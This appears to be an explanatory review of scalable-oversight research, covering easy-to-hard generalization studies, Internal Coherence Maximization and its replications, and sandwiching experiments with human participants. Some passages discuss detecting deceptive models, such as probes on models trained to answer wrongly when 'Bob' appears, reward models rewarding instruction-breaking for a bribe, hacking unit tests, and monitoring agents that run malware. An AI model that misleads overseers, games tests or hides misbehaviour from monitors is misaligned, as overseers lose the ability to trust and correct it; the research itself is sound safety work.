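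Models trained on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200 often improved on puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but the gain disappeared on the hardest ones. Training on easy puzzles seems to have moved the models towards doing well on easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones.

The untrained models were also a hard baseline to beat, because they had already learned from strong players' games in pretraining. The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty here because they describe the whole puzzle, while the models had to find only the first move. A puzzle that people find easy may also be hard for a model.

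### What makes a question hard

Most language datasets have no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues tried two substitutes. For the first, they trained models of several sizes on gold labels and defined a question's difficulty as the smallest size at which that model and all larger ones answered it correctly. They then trained new models on questions up to a given difficulty, using the same number of correctly labeled examples each time. Even with correct labels, accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder questions into the training data, though large models trained only on easy questions often did well.

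The second substitute was an Elo rating of each question's difficulty, computed from GPT-4's judgments of which question in a pair was easier. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions generalized well. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although a small model may find them easier because they give more context. If the ratings are noisy, the easy training set includes some hard questions, which makes generalization look better than it is.

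Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human judgements of difficulty. They used seven measures:

- the school grade at which students can typically answer the question
- an expert's rating
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how poorly smaller language models do on the question

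The models were less accurate on harder questions by nearly all of these measures, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that counts as hard in one experiment may count as easy in another.

### Nearly the whole gap, but the gap is small

Hase and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. ARC covers school science, and MMLU covers high-school and college science and mathematics. StrategyQA has yes/no trivia questions that combine several facts, and GSM8K has math word problems. The models learned from either 8 to 10 examples in the prompt or 160 training examples.

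Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), has the untrained model as its floor. Without examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 48.3% of college questions correctly. With high-school examples in the prompt it reached 53.5%, and with college examples 53.6%:

SGR = (53.5 − 48.3) / (53.6 − 48.3) = 0.98

The table shows their published estimates for this model, with 95% confidence intervals. They differ slightly from ratios of the rounded scores.

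| Dataset and measure | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC, kind of thinking | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 4 and 5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU, school level | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2 or 3 | 6 to 11 | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

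The estimates are high, but only two of the six are precise. The intervals are wide because the gaps are small and the hard test questions are few (333 for GSM8K). Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but the interval for StrategyQA includes zero (p = 0.079).

Some of their other measures of difficulty gave lower SGRs. When they sorted StrategyQA by question length, the model scored 60.7% without examples, 64.2% with short questions and 68.8% with long ones, an SGR of 0.43. When they sorted it by how poorly smaller models did, the model scored 66.6% with easy examples and 83.6% with hard ones. Despite this 17-point gap, the SGR was 0.70, because the untrained model scored only 26.9%.

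In one control experiment, Hase and colleagues replaced the examples with trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. Llama 2's accuracy on college questions rose from 48.8% to 52.7%, compared with 53.6% when it was given real college examples. The trivial questions, which had no relevant content, therefore produced about 80% of the gain. Hase and colleagues argue, correctly, that the models learned more than the format, since accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples. With Mixtral, the trivial questions produced only about 60% of the gain. But in this experiment most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model how to respond.

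This fits their explanation that a few examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, and Qwen-72B appeared to have trained on StrategyQA.

The study also found that when hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy labels more often than not gave better accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard labels. On MMLU, easy labels were also the better choice when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

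### An evaluator that only saw easy mathematics

Ten examples may be enough to elicit a fact from a model, but solving a competition problem takes a long chain of correct steps. Sun and colleagues therefore built their method around an evaluator, which only has to judge such chains. They used 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels, setting aside 500 for testing and 500 for validation.

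1. **Train a generator.** The researchers fine-tuned Llemma, a language model specialised in mathematics, on worked solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3.
2. **Train an evaluator.** A second model learned, also from levels 1 to 3, to judge whether each step of a solution is correct, whether the final answer is correct, or both.
3. **Rerank.** The generator wrote many solutions to each test problem. In weighted voting, each solution voted for its answer with a weight equal to the product of the evaluator's scores for its steps.
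4. **Reinforce.** Alternatively, the generator practised on problems from all five levels. Correct final answers earned a reward only on the easy problems. On the hard ones, the reward came entirely from the evaluator.

To see how reranking can help, suppose six of ten solutions give the answer 12 and four give 15. A plain majority vote chooses 12. If the evaluator gives the first group an average score of 0.2 and the second 0.6, the totals are 1.2 and 2.4, and weighted voting chooses 15.

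Weighted voting beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems. The 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% on the test set with 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote over 256 solutions. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator also improved the 34-billion-parameter generator, which is encouraging for using weaker models to check stronger ones.

The gains from reinforcement learning on hard problems were much smaller. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter generator, in per cent, with two sources of worked solutions:

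| Generator | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuned on levels 1–3 | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| The same, after reinforcement | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, fine-tuned on levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, after reinforcement | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, fine-tuned on all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that their score of 34.0% beats the previous best for a model of this kind, 33.0%, which used supervision at every difficulty level. The difference is five problems out of 500. The scores imply that about 262 of the test problems are hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on those problems means about three more were solved. Most of the improvement came on easy problems, where the generator had correct answers to learn from.

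The supervision also relied less on people than the design suggests. GPT-4 wrote the PRM800K solutions and ChatGPT wrote the MetaMath ones. People labelled the individual steps in PRM800K, but an automatic method estimated whether each MetaMath step was correct.

The same approach carried over to programming, with the evaluator trained on introductory exercises. Using it to choose the best of 16 programs raised a 34-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on interview-level problems from 19.4% to 25.8%. On competition problems, accuracy rose only from 8.5% to 10.0%, below the 11.3% a model trained on all levels reached with a single attempt.

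### When a plausible answer and a correct one differ

High accuracy on hard questions doesn't show which rule a model has learned, because correct answers are often also the most natural-sounding. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built tests that separate correct answers from natural-sounding ones. They fine-tuned reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of datasets. Six pairs went from easy to hard, with difficulty measured by how many English speakers could judge the task. After training on easy Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles found in intelligence tests, LLaMA-30B chose the better of two answers to much harder puzzles 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

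Their floor was an untrained model that simply prefers whichever response is more probable as text. They measured improvement as

differential elicitation = (trained score − floor) / best score

where the best score comes from fine-tuning on the test domain itself. If the trained model scored 75%, the floor 60% and the best 100%, the value would be 0.15.

This floor explained much of the apparent generalization. Across all the pairs, reward models tended to do well where the floor did well (correlation 0.7). They picked the more probable text, as the floor did, on 70% of test examples, but picked the better response on only 66%.

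Clymer and colleagues then wrote examples in which the natural-sounding response was wrong. The reward models gave higher scores to responses that disobeyed an instruction when the prompt offered $100 for doing so, and to responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Larger models generalized better to unfamiliar topics and harder questions, but on average no better to these examples. On the 15 most difficult pairs of training and test sets, two of them easy-to-hard, the best technique gained 12 points of differential elicitation out of a possible 48 or so, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

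#### Alice, Bob and the hard questions

Mallen and colleagues separated truth from output more directly, with their models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contains "Bob". Bob's mistakes follow a fixed rule in each dataset. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

Each of the 12 datasets had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition or the population of the city in a geography question. The easiest quarter of each dataset counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity for Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would reproduce Bob's mistakes, so only a probe that tracked the truth could do well.

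The best probe's average ROC AUC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 for Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87, which gives a PGR of 75%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, PGR was 89%. Probes on the model's middle layers tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

The result is a best case for two reasons. The researchers had already fine-tuned the models to answer correctly as Alice, which made the knowledge easier for a probe to find. And a model that misleads people of its own accord would not mark its false answers with a name. A later paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that probes and other easy-to-hard methods did significantly worse on datasets with complications such as a prominent feature unrelated to truth.

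### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Hase and colleagues concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought, while OpenAI's chess models gained nothing on the hardest puzzles. Differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results.

| Study | Training and test questions | Floor | Result on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Rated up to 800–1300, then 2000 or more | Model without fine-tuning | No gain |
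| Hase and colleagues | High school, then college, among others | Model without examples | Most of a small gap |
| Sun and colleagues | Levels 1–3, then 4–5 | Generator trained on levels 1–3 | 1 to 3 points from reinforcement |
| Clymer and colleagues, puzzles | Few able to judge the test questions | Preference for more probable text | 75% accuracy |
| Mallen and colleagues | Easiest quarter, then hardest quarter | Probe trained on Bob's answers | 75% of the gap |

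The size of the jump in difficulty matters even within one study. Hase and colleagues also gave Llama 2 examples from lower school grades and tested it on college questions. SGR was 0.98 with high-school examples, 0.74 with 8th-grade ones and 0.57 with 3rd-grade ones, though accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 51.3% over the same range. No two studies measure the jump on the same scale, so we can't say whether going from 3rd grade to college is a bigger jump than going from a chess rating of 1200 to 2000.

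A low floor makes the SGR and PGR look better. On GSM8K, the base model solved only 4.8% of all problems without examples, so almost any examples would recover part of the gap. On the hard problems, the model trained on easy examples solved 23.7% and the one trained on hard examples solved 28.2%. Training on easy examples therefore led to about a sixth fewer correct solutions, despite an SGR of 0.79. Mallen and colleagues' floor can even fall below chance, because Bob is systematically wrong. On one arithmetic dataset the floor was 0.26 and the ceiling 0.82, so a probe that guessed at random, scoring 0.5, would have a PGR of 43%.

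The studies also test different abilities. A multiple-choice question about college chemistry mostly tests whether the model has the relevant knowledge and can pick out the right answer. A hard competition problem requires more steps than any problem in the training data, and one wrong step ruins the solution.

### Reasoning models since 2025

Newer work has focused on that second kind of difficulty. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final answer. In *OMEGA* (2025), researchers trained models this way on mathematics problems from levels 1 and 2. Performance improved strongly on level 3, but the gains plateaued as problems became more complex. They concluded that the training does not reliably give models the skills that harder problems need.

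*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares five models, each trained on one level of difficulty. The models trained on levels 4 and 5 could also solve easy problems, but those trained on easier levels failed to generalize to harder ones. The researchers chose the version of each model that scored best on the test set, so the scores are probably too high, although this applied to all five models.

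How a model is trained affects how well it generalizes from easy problems to hard ones. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models fine-tuned on answers alone did well on familiar puzzles but much worse on larger versions, such as a box-pushing game with a bigger grid and more boxes. Training on written-out reasoning consistently helped. *Wan-R1* (2026) used only easy mazes to train a model that solves mazes by generating video. Its score fell from 40.1% on easy mazes to 6.0% on hard ones with ordinary fine-tuning, and from 97.0% to 57.2% with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned version had barely learned the easy mazes, so its drop is weak evidence about how it generalizes.

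Adding easy problems to training can also limit how well a model does on hard ones. *POPE* (2026) compares training on 256 hard problems with training on the same problems plus 256 easy ones. The model given the easy problems improved faster on the hard ones at first, but levelled off below the model trained on hard problems alone. Unlike in Sun and colleagues' test, both models could practise on the hard problems with correct rewards. The result still suggests that skill at easy problems doesn't by itself help a model find its first solution to a hard one.

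Experiments with small models on synthetic tasks suggest a narrower rule, that training needs both simple and moderately complex examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models trained on both generalized to more complex examples they had never seen. They failed entirely without the simple examples, and they also failed with only very simple ones. The paper leaves open how complex the training examples must be, which an overseer who can label only the easier problems would need to know before relying on this method.

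## Elicitation without labels, measured against weak and gold labels

The easy-to-hard design still needs someone to label the easy problems. Unsupervised elicitation aims to get a pretrained model to apply what it knows to a task without any outside labels. As in the earlier designs, the ceiling is the score of the same model trained on gold labels. There is no weak supervisor to provide a floor, so researchers use the model's score before training. The share of the gap between the two that a method recovers is then the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with a label-free method in place of easy labels. A share close to 1 seems to mean that the labels were unnecessary, but that conclusion depends on whether the floor and ceiling are sound.

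### How Internal Coherence Maximization chooses its labels

The best-known method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Two of them, Collin Burns and Jan Leike, had also worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper. ICM turns a task into true-or-false claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

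U = α × Σ log p(label i | claim i, all other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. The model assigns a probability to each claim's label, given all the other claims and their labels. Simple rules identify the contradictions. For instance, two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be correct, and A and B can't each be better than the other.

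Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims comparing hacking unit tests with writing correct code. Labels that favour lying and hacking would satisfy the rules, but the model can predict the labels from one another more easily when they favour honesty and correct code, because those labels fit the concept of harmlessness it has learned. The rules are needed because identical labels are also easy to predict.

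Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. **Start.** It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and removes contradictions.
2. **Label a claim.** It picks a claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the others. The claim may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
3. **Repair.** If the new label contradicts another, it compares the consistent options for the pair and keeps the one with the highest U.
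4. **Accept or reject.** It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search.
5. **Train.** The researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels, or put them in its prompt as examples.

With the published settings, T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step, so a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and a 2% chance at the thousandth step. The repair step matters because the penalty for contradictions is small. At the usual α of 50, one contradictory pair lowers U about as much as a single label's probability falling from 0.90 to 0.86.

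### Comparisons with gold labels and with single annotators

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges solutions to GSM8K's word problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. They used the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter base version for the others, with 2,048 to 2,560 training examples per task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

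| Training labels | GSM8K-verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Gold | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| One human annotator per example | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |

By these numbers, ICM recovers about 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. Alpaca has no gold ceiling, because its training labels record one person's choice for each pair, while its test labels are the majority choice of four people. ICM beat training on single annotators' labels by 2.5 points, but we don't know how far both fell short of training on more reliable labels.

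Wen and colleagues also tested prompted commercial chat models and an older label-free method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. It reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. None of their baselines used labels from a weaker model, so their experiments don't show whether ignoring a weak supervisor works better than training on its labels.

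The closest they came was a task on which models outperform people, judging which of two blog posts was written by a man. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% of the time on the 48 training examples they labelled. Prompting the model with those labels did much worse than ICM, which scored 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from gold labels. But 48 labels that are barely more accurate than chance are a poor example of weak supervision. Anthropic's later retest included both approaches, and neither closed much of the gap on chat preference.

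In another test, the researchers flipped gold labels at random until they were as inaccurate as ICM's labels. Prompts containing ICM's labels gave substantially better results than prompts containing the flipped ones. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, random errors were the easiest for students to overcome. One explanation is that ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would make anyway, so repeating them does little harm. A prompt also holds few examples, so random errors have less chance to average out.

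ICM fails when the concept that people want isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also used ICM's labels to train reward models for Claude assistants. Its forum announcement said that both the reward model and the resulting assistant beat versions trained with human supervision. A later version of the paper, which scores the assistants with a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, reports that the two assistants did equally well on average, with the unsupervised one better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

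### Simple methods that come almost as close

In a comment under the announcement, Fabien Roger of Anthropic reported that a version of ICM for probes recovered about 100% of the gap on several standard datasets. He later added that follow-up work had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for ICM's success. That work is *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which Roger co-authored.

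They split ICM into its components and tested simple methods built from them. One puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. Another, bootstrapping, asks the untrained model for answers, puts eight of them in a prompt as examples, and uses the new answers as examples in a longer prompt. They also tried enforcing consistency. On GSM8K, for example, they marked as correct the solution the model was most confident in and any other solution with the same final answer, and marked the rest as wrong.

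| Method | Share recovered, prompting | Share recovered, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover the different datasets. The ceiling is a prompt with many gold labels for the prompting results and a model fine-tuned on gold labels for the fine-tuning results. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of prompting with gold labels. This matches Hase and colleagues' result with trivial questions. Labels mattered more on GSM8K, where random labels reached at most about 61% and gold labels reached about 68%.

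*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why such a simple loop can rival ICM. It treats debate, bootstrapping and ICM as ways of finding answers that are jointly probable under the pretrained model, and argues that this works as regularization because it favours the explanation that is simplest given what the model has already learned. But a widespread false belief can also be simple and coherent, so the argument depends on pretraining having made the truth the more natural pattern.

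#### Problems with the floor and with TruthfulQA

Some of ICM's apparent gain came from baselines that scored too low because prompts in the original code ended with a space. Llama models normally attach the space to the start of the next word, so after a stray space they tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved the untrained model slightly and improved prompting with random labels more.

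On the blog task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model and 78% with gold labels, compared with about 65% and 80% in the original paper. They don't fully know why the results differ. The gap between the untrained model and gold labels shrinks from about 15 points to 3, which is too small for the share of it that a method recovers to mean much.

The TruthfulQA results have a more basic problem, because the consistency rule uses the gold labels. It requires answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their gold labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. A model may not know that Saint Petersburg is wrong, but if it knows that London is a capital, the rule makes it reject both. Shrivastava and colleagues kept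 the rule for comparison with the original results, but they warn that it may inflate their own. The 97% on TruthfulQA is therefore not a clean measure of what the method achieves without labels.

### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Wen and colleagues at first doubted their results, which looked too good. They reran the experiments on several datasets, removed the labels from the data files before one rerun, and had a co-author replicate the findings on another model with separate code.

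When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM with the official code, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65%, then fell to 60%. The original team confirmed that the settings matched those used for the published results, and other researchers told Shrivastava's group of similar problems. The group chose not to report the best score because stopping the search at the peak would require gold labels, as it did in OpenAI's early-stopping experiment.

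The amount of computation required makes further checks harder. Each new label requires at least one calculation for every claim labelled so far, so labelling n claims takes at least n²/2 calculations. That is about 33,000 for 256 claims and 3.3 million for 2,560. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four high-end graphics processors, labelling 256 claims took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Wen and colleagues describe a variant that needs less computation, replacing the long prompts with fine-tuning on batches of labels.

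An outside group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), had more success applying ICM to moral judgements with four open models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model on Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. The gains were small on questions of utilitarian reasoning, where accuracy rose from 52% to 60% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

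However, the comparison with human labels is less controlled than it looks. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as fine-tuning chat models, whereas ICM started from base models. Because ICM is expensive, they also limited all their analyses to a sample of 2,024 of Norm Bank's 1.7 million judgements, so the comparison reveals little about how well fine-tuning on more human labels would work.

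### What a gold ceiling measures

A gold ceiling is the score a particular model reaches with a particular number of correct labels, and it usually rises with more labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the increase for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on several of OpenAI's language datasets. They set the cost of a gold label at one unit and that of a label from a small Qwen model at a tenth of a unit, then looked for the best mixture at each budget. Average accuracy was 77% with a budget of 257 units, 82% with 1,025 and 87% with 4,097.

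Suppose a label-free method scores 82% and the floor is 58%, which is roughly the accuracy Mallen and Belrose got by prompting with a few weak labels. The method recovers the whole gap between floor and ceiling when measured against the 82% ceiling, but only 83% of it when measured against the 87% ceiling.

Shrivastava and colleagues found the same effect on the datasets used for ICM. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Increasing the examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000 raised the accuracy of gold fine-tuning by roughly 10 percentage points. The simple methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Nobody has tested ICM at that size. If its 77% on GSM8K stayed the same while the ceiling rose from 78% to 88%, the share of the gap it closes would fall from 96% to about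 72%.

Wen and colleagues' reward models show that the choice of ceiling can reverse a conclusion. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6%. When the human-supervised model also had 5,000 pairs, it beat ICM on average. On two difficult test sets, that human-supervised model reached 66%, while most of the reward models were close to guessing. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM stayed slightly ahead even when both methods had 5,000 pairs.

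The small ceiling has a reasonable defence. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect, as EleutherAI did, that gold labels can teach the model something new, and a method that only draws out existing knowledge can't be expected to match that. But the number of labels needed to bring out what a model knows varies by model. On MMLU, Mallen and Belrose found that 256 or 1,024 gold labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten. A ceiling built from 2,000 labels may be nearly complete for one model and far too low for another.

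Their label prices also suggest a fairer way to compare label-free, weak and gold supervision. Buying only weak labels worked best with small budgets, buying a mixture worked best with medium ones, and buying only gold labels worked best from about 1,024 units. A label-free method would need computation but no labels, so it could be included at every budget, either alone or as a first stage before using a few gold labels. No one seems to have run that comparison.

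### Three conditions that the usual datasets leave out

Even with a realistic ceiling, the datasets may be too easy. In GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca, truth or quality is the most obvious difference between the examples, the training data contain about as many true claims as false ones, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* removes these advantages one at a time. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) summarise the same experiments in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The experiments covered prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and several kinds of probe, some trained without labels and some on an easy labelled task, comparing numbers.

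**Features more salient than truth.** The researchers added a line to GSM8K problems in which a professor endorses one of two solutions, chosen at random. For most methods, this lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, while extra exclamation marks and other punctuation lowered it by less than 5 and changes of tense by less than 2.

Naturally occurring features interfered more. When the prompt asked whether fact-checked political statements were correct, most methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only an ensemble of probes avoided this. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

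**Unbalanced data.** People looking for rare misbehaviour will have mostly innocent examples. To test this case, the researchers used sequences of computer commands written by AI agents, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and made 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences safe. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, only the probe trained on comparisons of numbers got above a ROC AUC of 0.75. That probe, which was not trained on the unbalanced data, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. On GSM8K, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong.

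**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which are neither true nor false. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and spread the scores of the mathematical claims widely. The researchers measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / [½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(opinions) + ¼ (difference in means)²]

If the two kinds of claim have identical scores, the result is 50%. If their means are equal but the opinions' variance is a tenth as large, the result is 91%. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some separated correct from incorrect mathematics with a ROC AUC above 0.8. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

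Combining many probes helped in some cases, as did training one probe on both unlabelled hard examples and labelled easy ones, but no method was reliable across the three conditions. Someone who relied on such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people can't notice would have no gold labels to show that it wasn't working.

Canavan and colleagues left out ICM and all fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods, and they call some of their datasets unrealistic. Weak labels might do better here than no labels, because even an inaccurate supervisor that judges facts rather than politics gives the student some evidence of which question to answer. Testing this would need only a small model trained to judge the same political statements.

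## Sandwiching experiments with human participants

The experiments described so far used models or answer keys for supervision. Sandwiching experiments use people, who improve with practice and form opinions about the system they are checking.

### From Cotra's proposal to a protocol

Cotra's main example in 2021 was health advice. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, had been trained on far more text about illness than strangers on the internet had read, but by default it imitated those strangers instead of giving the best advice it could. She suggested first training such a model with feedback from experts, then looking for a way for non-experts to get the same result. For instance, people who can't program might train a coding model, and people who speak only one language might train a translation model. She expected them to need help from other models, such as explanations of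 technical terms.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, took up the untested proposal in 2022. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs badly when simply asked to do the task.

The model in the middle of the sandwich is misaligned in this sense because it has most of the knowledge the task requires but doesn't use it reliably. The non-experts below it and the experts above it both want the task done well but differ in skill and knowledge.

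In an inner loop, the non-experts work on the model and the experts then check the result. In an outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that outperforms every expert.

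To simplify their first experiment, the researchers replaced the experts with an answer key, let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and tried only one oversight method.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues had participants answer two sets of multiple-choice questions by conversing with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that RLHF had trained to be helpful. The MMLU questions come largely from practice exams and often need specialist knowledge that participants lacked. The QuALITY questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

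The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it. The assistant didn't see the question automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also reset the conversation and ask the same question again, with the assistant having no memory of its earlier answer. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the five people on each task.

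| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 written-out chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Confident answers count for more in the votes. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the one for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

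A single person working with the model beat the model's best solo score by about 10 points on both tasks. That gain is about 40% of the gap between the model's best solo score and the expert estimate on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY.

Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, some turned each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that supported the answer and then looked for it in the text.

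#### Why it is only a baseline

Bowman and colleagues call plain conversation a trivial baseline against which to measure methods such as debate. They don't consider it good enough for overseeing more capable systems.

One reason is that participants were sometimes confidently wrong. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% with the assistant. On the MMLU questions where the weighted vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

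Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it meant they didn't have to decide without an answer key whether a method was reliable enough to use, which is a central difficulty of oversight.

The researchers also excluded one person from each task. These people had scored 84% and 89% without help, which was better than the model. Excluding them fits the design, because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. With them included, the average for people working alone would rise to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

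### A simple rule that could explain the gain

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from these conversations. On MMLU, participants were significantly less likely to answer correctly when they went beyond a single exchange with the model, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. They suggest that part of the gain may come from participants following a simple rule of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

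As an invented example of this rule, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%. With the rule, the person scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. These figures are close to the real ones for MMLU, although the person in the example never judges anything the model says.

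The reanalysis isn't conclusive. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The rule also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. But if the rule explains much of the MMLU result, the advantage depends on people knowing things the model doesn't and will shrink as models learn more.

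### Two studies outside the participants' knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few people know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI's own answer was right exactly 75% of the time.

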